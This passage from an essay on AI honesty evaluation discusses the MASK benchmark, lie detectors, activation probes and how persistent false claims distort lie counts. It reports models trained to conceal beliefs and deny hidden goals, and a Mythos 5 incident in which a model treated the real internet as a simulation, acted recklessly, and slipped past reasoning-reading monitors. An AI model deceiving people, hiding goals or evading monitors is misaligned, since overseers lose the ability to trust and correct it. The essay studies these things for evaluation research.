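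For Mythos 5, failure to check an earlier commitment explains more. It accounts for the decline in acknowledgement, the rapid fading of the reminders' effect, and much of the gap between what the fresh copies said and what the original did. But the research model's behavior shows that checking is not a complete remedy. If a model behaves as though it wants a particular answer, its checks can be biased toward that answer too.

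Someone who thinks the claims were beliefs can reply that a person who badly wants to finish a job may also come to believe whatever makes it permissible, and then waver when asked in private. Mythos 5 also drew conclusions from its claim, which would be odd if it were only repeating the word "simulation". For example, it reasoned that a payment service inside a simulation might have a button for making pretend payments.

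This reply works well for the research model, which acted on whatever it said about reality in its reasoning. I find it less convincing for Mythos 5. The claim guided some of Mythos 5's expectations, and the model dropped it when directly contradicted. But the model's probability estimates shifted under questioning, and ordinary evidence barely changed its actions. Schwitzgebel's in-between description seems to fit this mixture best, unless further experiments show that recklessness alone explains why the actions stayed the same.

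## What this means for testing whether a model is honest

When a model makes a false statement, as Mythos 5 did when it called the real internet a simulation, whether it was mistaken or dishonest depends on what it believed at the time. A lie is usually defined as an assertion that the speaker believes to be false, and many definitions add that the speaker wants the listener to accept it. Even a true statement can therefore be a lie. GPT-Live-1 would have been lying if it had said "four" only to placate Husk while still believing "three".

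Someone who knows only that a statement is false can't tell whether it is a lie. An honesty test must also establish what the model believes, which is much harder when the model keeps making a false claim after being shown evidence against it.

### The MASK benchmark

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) set out to separate honesty from accuracy, which many earlier tests had confused. They wrote 1,500 test items, each about a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.

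Each test item includes a prompt that gives the model a reason to say something false, such as making a press statement look better. In separate conversations, the model answers three neutral questions about the same fact. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, the model also answers two indirect questions, to check that its answers are consistent. A second model then reads all the replies and records which answer each one commits to.

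The last step compares what the model says under pressure with its neutral answers. If the neutral answers agree with one another, they count as the model's belief, and a statement under pressure that contradicts this belief is a lie. Ren and colleagues don't count a lie if the neutral answers conflict or the model dodges the question under pressure. Comparing the belief with the truth gives a separate score for accuracy.

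Among ten prominent models of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, on 26.6% of items, and Grok 2 lied most often, on 63%. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to lie more.

Part of the link between model size and lying comes from how the scoring treats models with no consistent belief. Llama 3.2-1B, a tiny model, lied on only 13.1% of items, half as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But it also answered honestly on only 13.9%, compared with Claude's 47.6%. On the remaining 73%, it either dodged the question or had no consistent belief to contradict. When Ren and colleagues excluded the items on which a model had no belief, the link weakened but did not disappear.

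The researchers also checked their labels by asking GPT-4o, after it had answered under pressure, whether its answer had been truthful. They asked this outside the model's assigned role, and its replies matched their labels in 83.6% of cases. This suggests that the test does detect lying, at least in a model that will admit to it.

Many of the prompts ask the model to play a role, which is a harder problem. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes a MASK prompt that casts the model as a Secret Service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that all was well, but it also described its own posture and expression, as a novelist would. It may have treated the prompt as a writing exercise, in which case it was not trying to deceive anyone.

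### Honesty tests in 2026

Laboratories still used MASK in 2026, though not always with the same grading. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* reports a dishonesty rate of 0.67% on MASK-Rectified, a version that does not count a response as a lie if the model is obviously and knowingly playing a role. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports 1.90% for the next model. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises Anthropic's results as honesty rates of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

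The choice of grading can have practical consequences. According to the blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an earlier xAI policy set a limit of 50% dishonesty on MASK, and the company then released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%. The fall from 71.9% to 0.67% may not all be progress, because both the model and the grading changed. Only scoring the same responses with both grading methods would show how much each change contributed.

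xAI also reports how often its models abandon a correct answer when a user confidently states a wrong one: 0.01% for Grok 4.5 and 0.04% for Grok 4.6. A model that never changed any answer would do well on both that test and MASK, provided it held its false beliefs consistently. Neither test measures whether a model drops a false claim when it sees good evidence.

Other researchers have tried to detect lies directly. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that a model trained to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might instead have come to believe the claim, or have learned to say the words by reflex. They therefore trained 13 models to conceal something, such as a belief that the user is a woman, and kept only examples in which the model's reasoning stated the hidden belief.

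They then tested four lie detectors, scoring each by the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest statements it correctly identified as honest. Guessing would score 0.5. When prompts told ordinary models to lie, the three detectors that used activations or token probabilities scored between 0.81 and 0.85. On the specially trained models, they scored between 0.50 and 0.65. A judge that read the model's reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief, which favours such a judge.

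Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that their method is circular. To label a statement as a lie, they must first show that the model believes the opposite, which is already a form of lie detection. Their tests can therefore include only lies that some method can detect.

*Telling FIBS* later reported better results with two models that both deny having a particular hidden goal, though only one of them is lying. A probe that read activations across many layers and words scored 99.5% at separating the true denials from the lies, where chance is 50%. No test of the words alone could have done this, because the denials were the same.

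Researchers also disagree about role play. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when a prompt has told it to be someone else. The reason given is that a user who reads a falsehood is misinformed whether or not the model was acting. By this definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says that the Earth is flat. xAI's grading would not count that as a lie if the role play was obvious.

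### How persistence disturbs the count

A model can get a good honesty score by being consistently wrong. Gemini 3, asked neutrally in November 2025, would have said that the year was 2024. If it had said the same under pressure, MASK would have recorded an honest answer and an inaccurate belief. This follows from the definition of a lie, but anyone who took the score as a measure of trustworthiness would be misled.

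A developer could also improve a model's honesty score by making it believe its falsehoods. Suppose a campaign's chatbot says that Kansas voters approved the 2022 abortion amendment but answers neutral questions about the vote correctly. Under MASK, that claim counts as a lie. If the developer then trained the model on thousands of documents reporting that the amendment had passed, as Slocum and colleagues did, the same claim would count as honest.

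A second difficulty is that a model's beliefs may change during a conversation. MASK assumes that what a model believes under a neutral prompt is still what it believes under pressure. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* reports that when Gemini was told it was Qwen, a model from another company, it was very hard to talk out of this. With MASK prompts, a single sentence telling Gemini to stop role-playing was almost always enough to change its answer. The paper concludes that the Qwen prompt may have changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was an error and not a lie.

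*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found such changes inside a model. The researchers gave Gemma 3 27B a scripted conversation in which it appeared to have praised the spiritual power of chakras and finally called itself a god. Its accuracy on questions about those claims fell from 77.8% to zero, while its accuracy on general science fell only from 99% to 95%. A probe that had separated true from false answers before the conversation tended to rate the false answers about chakras as true afterwards.

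Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role. In another script, two copies of a model argued over whether they were conscious, and the probe's readings flipped as the model took each side. People don't usually change their beliefs that quickly. Whether the model was playing a role or changing its beliefs, a belief measured at the start of a conversation may be a poor guide to the model's state an hour later.

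New evidence causes a third difficulty because it can change what a model believes, what it asserts, both, or neither. Suppose a model believes a false claim, reads a document that refutes it, and then answers again. A test that measured the model's belief only before it read the document would misjudge its honesty in the two cases where the belief changed.

| | Belief changes | Belief stays the same |
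|---|---|---|
| **Assertion changes** | Honest correction, scored as a lie | Insincere concession, scored as a lie |
| **Assertion stays the same** | Lie, scored as honest | Honest error, scored as honest |

Ren and colleagues avoid this by excluding prompts that offer new evidence. This suits their purpose, but it means MASK provides little information about models that keep a claim after seeing evidence against it. One of its six categories, "Doubling Down", comes close, since it tests whether a model stands by a falsehood it has already told. But Kumaran and colleagues found that merely seeing its own earlier answer made Gemma more confident in it. If the same happens in this category, some apparent lies may occur because the model failed to check its earlier answer.

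Researchers could instead assume that a model believes whatever the evidence in front of it clearly shows. *Telling FIBS* does this for most of its training data. If a search result in the context contains a fact and the model then denies it, the denial is labeled a "knowing falsehood". This is a reasonable way to label 163,016 transcripts, and it is usually right when the model has no reason to doubt the result. But the same rule would label every error that a model repeats after seeing clear evidence against it as a knowing falsehood. For example, it would treat GPT-Live-1 as knowing that "seventeen" has four e's because the model had just spelled the word.

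A probe trained on such labels also worked on models that denied having hidden goals, even though nothing in those conversations contradicted the denials. This suggests that it learned to detect more than conflicts between a model's statements and its context. Tests have yet to show whether it would also flag a model that had misread a document or failed to compare the document with its own earlier answer.

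### An example with 100 false statements

This example uses invented numbers to show how much the result depends on the method. Suppose a model has made 100 false statements, each after a document in the conversation had clearly refuted it. To find out how many were lies, a tester tries three ways of determining what the model believed.

The tester first asks the model, in the same conversation, whether it believes what it just said. The tester then gives a fresh copy of the model the question and the document, but not the earlier claim, and treats the copy's answer as the original's belief. Finally, the tester uses a truth probe to check whether the original's activations favour the false claim or the true answer. A statement is a lie if it contradicts the belief found this way.

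| Number of statements | Model's own report | Fresh copy's answer | Probe favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Believes the claim | False | False claim |
| 35 | Believes the claim | True | False claim |
| 20 | Believes the claim | True | True answer |
| 10 | Believes the claim | False | True answer |
| 5 | Does not believe it | True | True answer |
| **Lies counted** | **5** | **60** | **35** |

The model's behaviour is the same in every column, but the share counted as lies ranges from 5% to 60%. All three methods agree on only 35 statements, counting 30 as errors and 5 as lies.

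The 35 statements in the second row are what we would expect if the model had committed to an answer and stopped checking it. The fresh copy had not committed to an answer, so it read the document correctly. The probe favoured the false claim, perhaps because it followed whichever answer the model was defending, as Tran's probe did. Calling these statements lies would mean inferring what the model believed from what a copy of it would have said in a different conversation. Cooney and colleagues reject that inference because they count a statement as a lie only if the model holds the contrary belief in the context where it makes the statement.

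For the ten statements in the fourth row, the probe might have picked up information from the document that the model was not using. The 20 in the third row are better candidates for lies, because two different methods suggest that the model had the right answer. Even then, the model could have had the information and never connected it with its claim.

Smaller choices also change the count. Suppose the fresh copy got 20 of its 60 correct answers only because it had the document. A tester who asked a neutral question of the kind MASK uses, without the document, would then count 40 lies instead of 60. If the tester instead assumed that the model believed whatever the document clearly showed, all 100 statements would count as knowing falsehoods. If the tester took each assertion as proof of belief, no statement could count as a lie.

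### What each view recommends

The distinction between errors and lies is most useful to those who think persistent claims can be beliefs. They would ask what the model believed when it made the statement, so its answer to a neutral question in another conversation is only indirect evidence. The distinction is worth keeping because errors and lies need different remedies. A model that is mistaken about a returns policy needs a better document or a reason to reread the one it has, but a model that knows the policy and misstates it may do so again even with a better document.

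This standard is currently very hard to meet. Cooney and colleagues describe a "strong hope" that lie detectors could support claims such as being 95% sure that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. They judge this far out of reach. The results in *Telling FIBS* make it look more achievable, but only where researchers already knew from the training which models had the goal.

Someone who doubts that models have beliefs would also doubt that they can lie, and would measure reliability instead: how often the model states something false, on which subjects, and how often it still does so after seeing a good correction. In the example, this tester would report 100 uncorrected falsehoods and the number of corrections that succeeded, which the count of lies leaves out. This approach fits the "weak hope" of Cooney and colleagues, who suggest that a detector could be useful to auditors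 even if it responds to general misbehaviour and not to lying as such.

However, a model's average reliability doesn't show when it makes false statements. Two models might each make false statements 2% of the time, one at random and the other only when an auditor asks about the model's own conduct. The second is far more dangerous. A tester can detect this pattern without deciding whether the model has beliefs, but only by comparing the error rate when a falsehood would serve some purpose with the rate when it would not.

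Testers who share Schwitzgebel's in-between view would report separately how often the model repeats a claim when answering plain questions, when doing calculations and after a web search. This kind of report is the most accurate when the model's tendencies are mixed, but it is long, hard to compare between models and awkward for anyone who needs a limit like xAI's 50%.

For most purposes, the sensible default is to report reliability, broken down by situation. Testers should reserve the word "lie" for statements where independent methods agree that the model believed the contrary at the time. In the example, between 5 and 25 statements would qualify, depending on whether the tester requires all three methods to agree or only the fresh copy and the probe.

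### Rules for evaluators

Fouilhé and colleagues found that wording alone can change a model's answer, so testers should vary the wording of their questions. They should also repeat each prompt, because a single run can miss lies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% of MASK items in a single run, but it lied at least once in ten runs on 42.1% of them.

Asking about 1,500 items in five wordings, before and after showing the model evidence, takes 15,000 answers even without repeats. Varying the wording can't expose a lie that the model tells consistently, and some inconsistent answers reflect carelessness rather than the lack of a belief. Testers should report inconsistent items as a separate category, or a model like Llama 3.2-1B will look honest because it has no settled answers.

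Testers can tell an honest correction from a lie if they measure the model's belief before and after it sees the evidence, but not if they measure it only once. It is best to ask about the belief in a copy of the conversation and then discard the copy, because a model that has answered once may defend that answer later. Testers also have to write good evidence against each false claim and include true claims that a user disputes without evidence. Otherwise they will reward a model for giving way whenever a user disagrees.

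This method fails if the question makes the copy consider something the original never did, which may have happened when Järviniemi and colleagues asked models about harm.

Comparing what a model says with what it does can reveal a belief that the model denies. One of Cooney and colleagues' models said it had no information about the user's gender. But when the user asked for a French translation of "I went to the bakery", it used the feminine form, "je suis allée". The two models built on the newer version of Qwen acted on their trained belief about the user's gender in 78% of unfamiliar tasks like this one, and those built on the older version did so in 60%.

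Each claim needs its own task, though, and a realistic task may need a safe copy of the software the model would use. A mistaken model and a reckless one may also take the same action, as the Mythos 5 incident showed, so a tester would have to vary the stakes and the evidence separately to tell them apart.

Finally, testers should not infer what a model believes from its own report alone, a mistake Anthropic acknowledged making about Claude. The same applies to a model's reasoning. When Anthropic ran new monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitors that read the model's reasoning missed the incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated.

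More careful questions may help. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) uses one question to measure how committed a model is to an answer and another to measure how strongly it believes the answer is true. A model that was only defending its earlier answer might score high on the first and low on the second. However, both scores still rely on the model's own answers.

The usual alternative is a probe, which requires access to the model's activations, and outside testers often don't have that access for commercial models. Probes can also respond to properties other than truth. Von Klinski and colleagues ran three tests on eight earlier probes, using cases in which truth conflicted with some other property of the answer, and each probe failed at least one test. In one test, a prompt asked for the answer in square brackets, and the researchers supplied a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong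 one in square brackets. Nearly all the probes tended to rate the wrong answer as more truthful because it followed the instruction.

In another test, von Klinski and colleagues used examples to make false answers more probable than true ones, and several probes then did little better than chance, or worse. This matters for persistence because a model that has repeated a false claim several times has also become very likely to say it again. A probe that partly measures probability could therefore indicate that the model believes the claim when it has only repeated it. The researchers also trained a new probe on examples in which instructions required false answers, and it passed all three tests. Before relying on any probe to judge a persistent claim, testers should check it on false answers that the model has already repeated and demonstrably knows are false.
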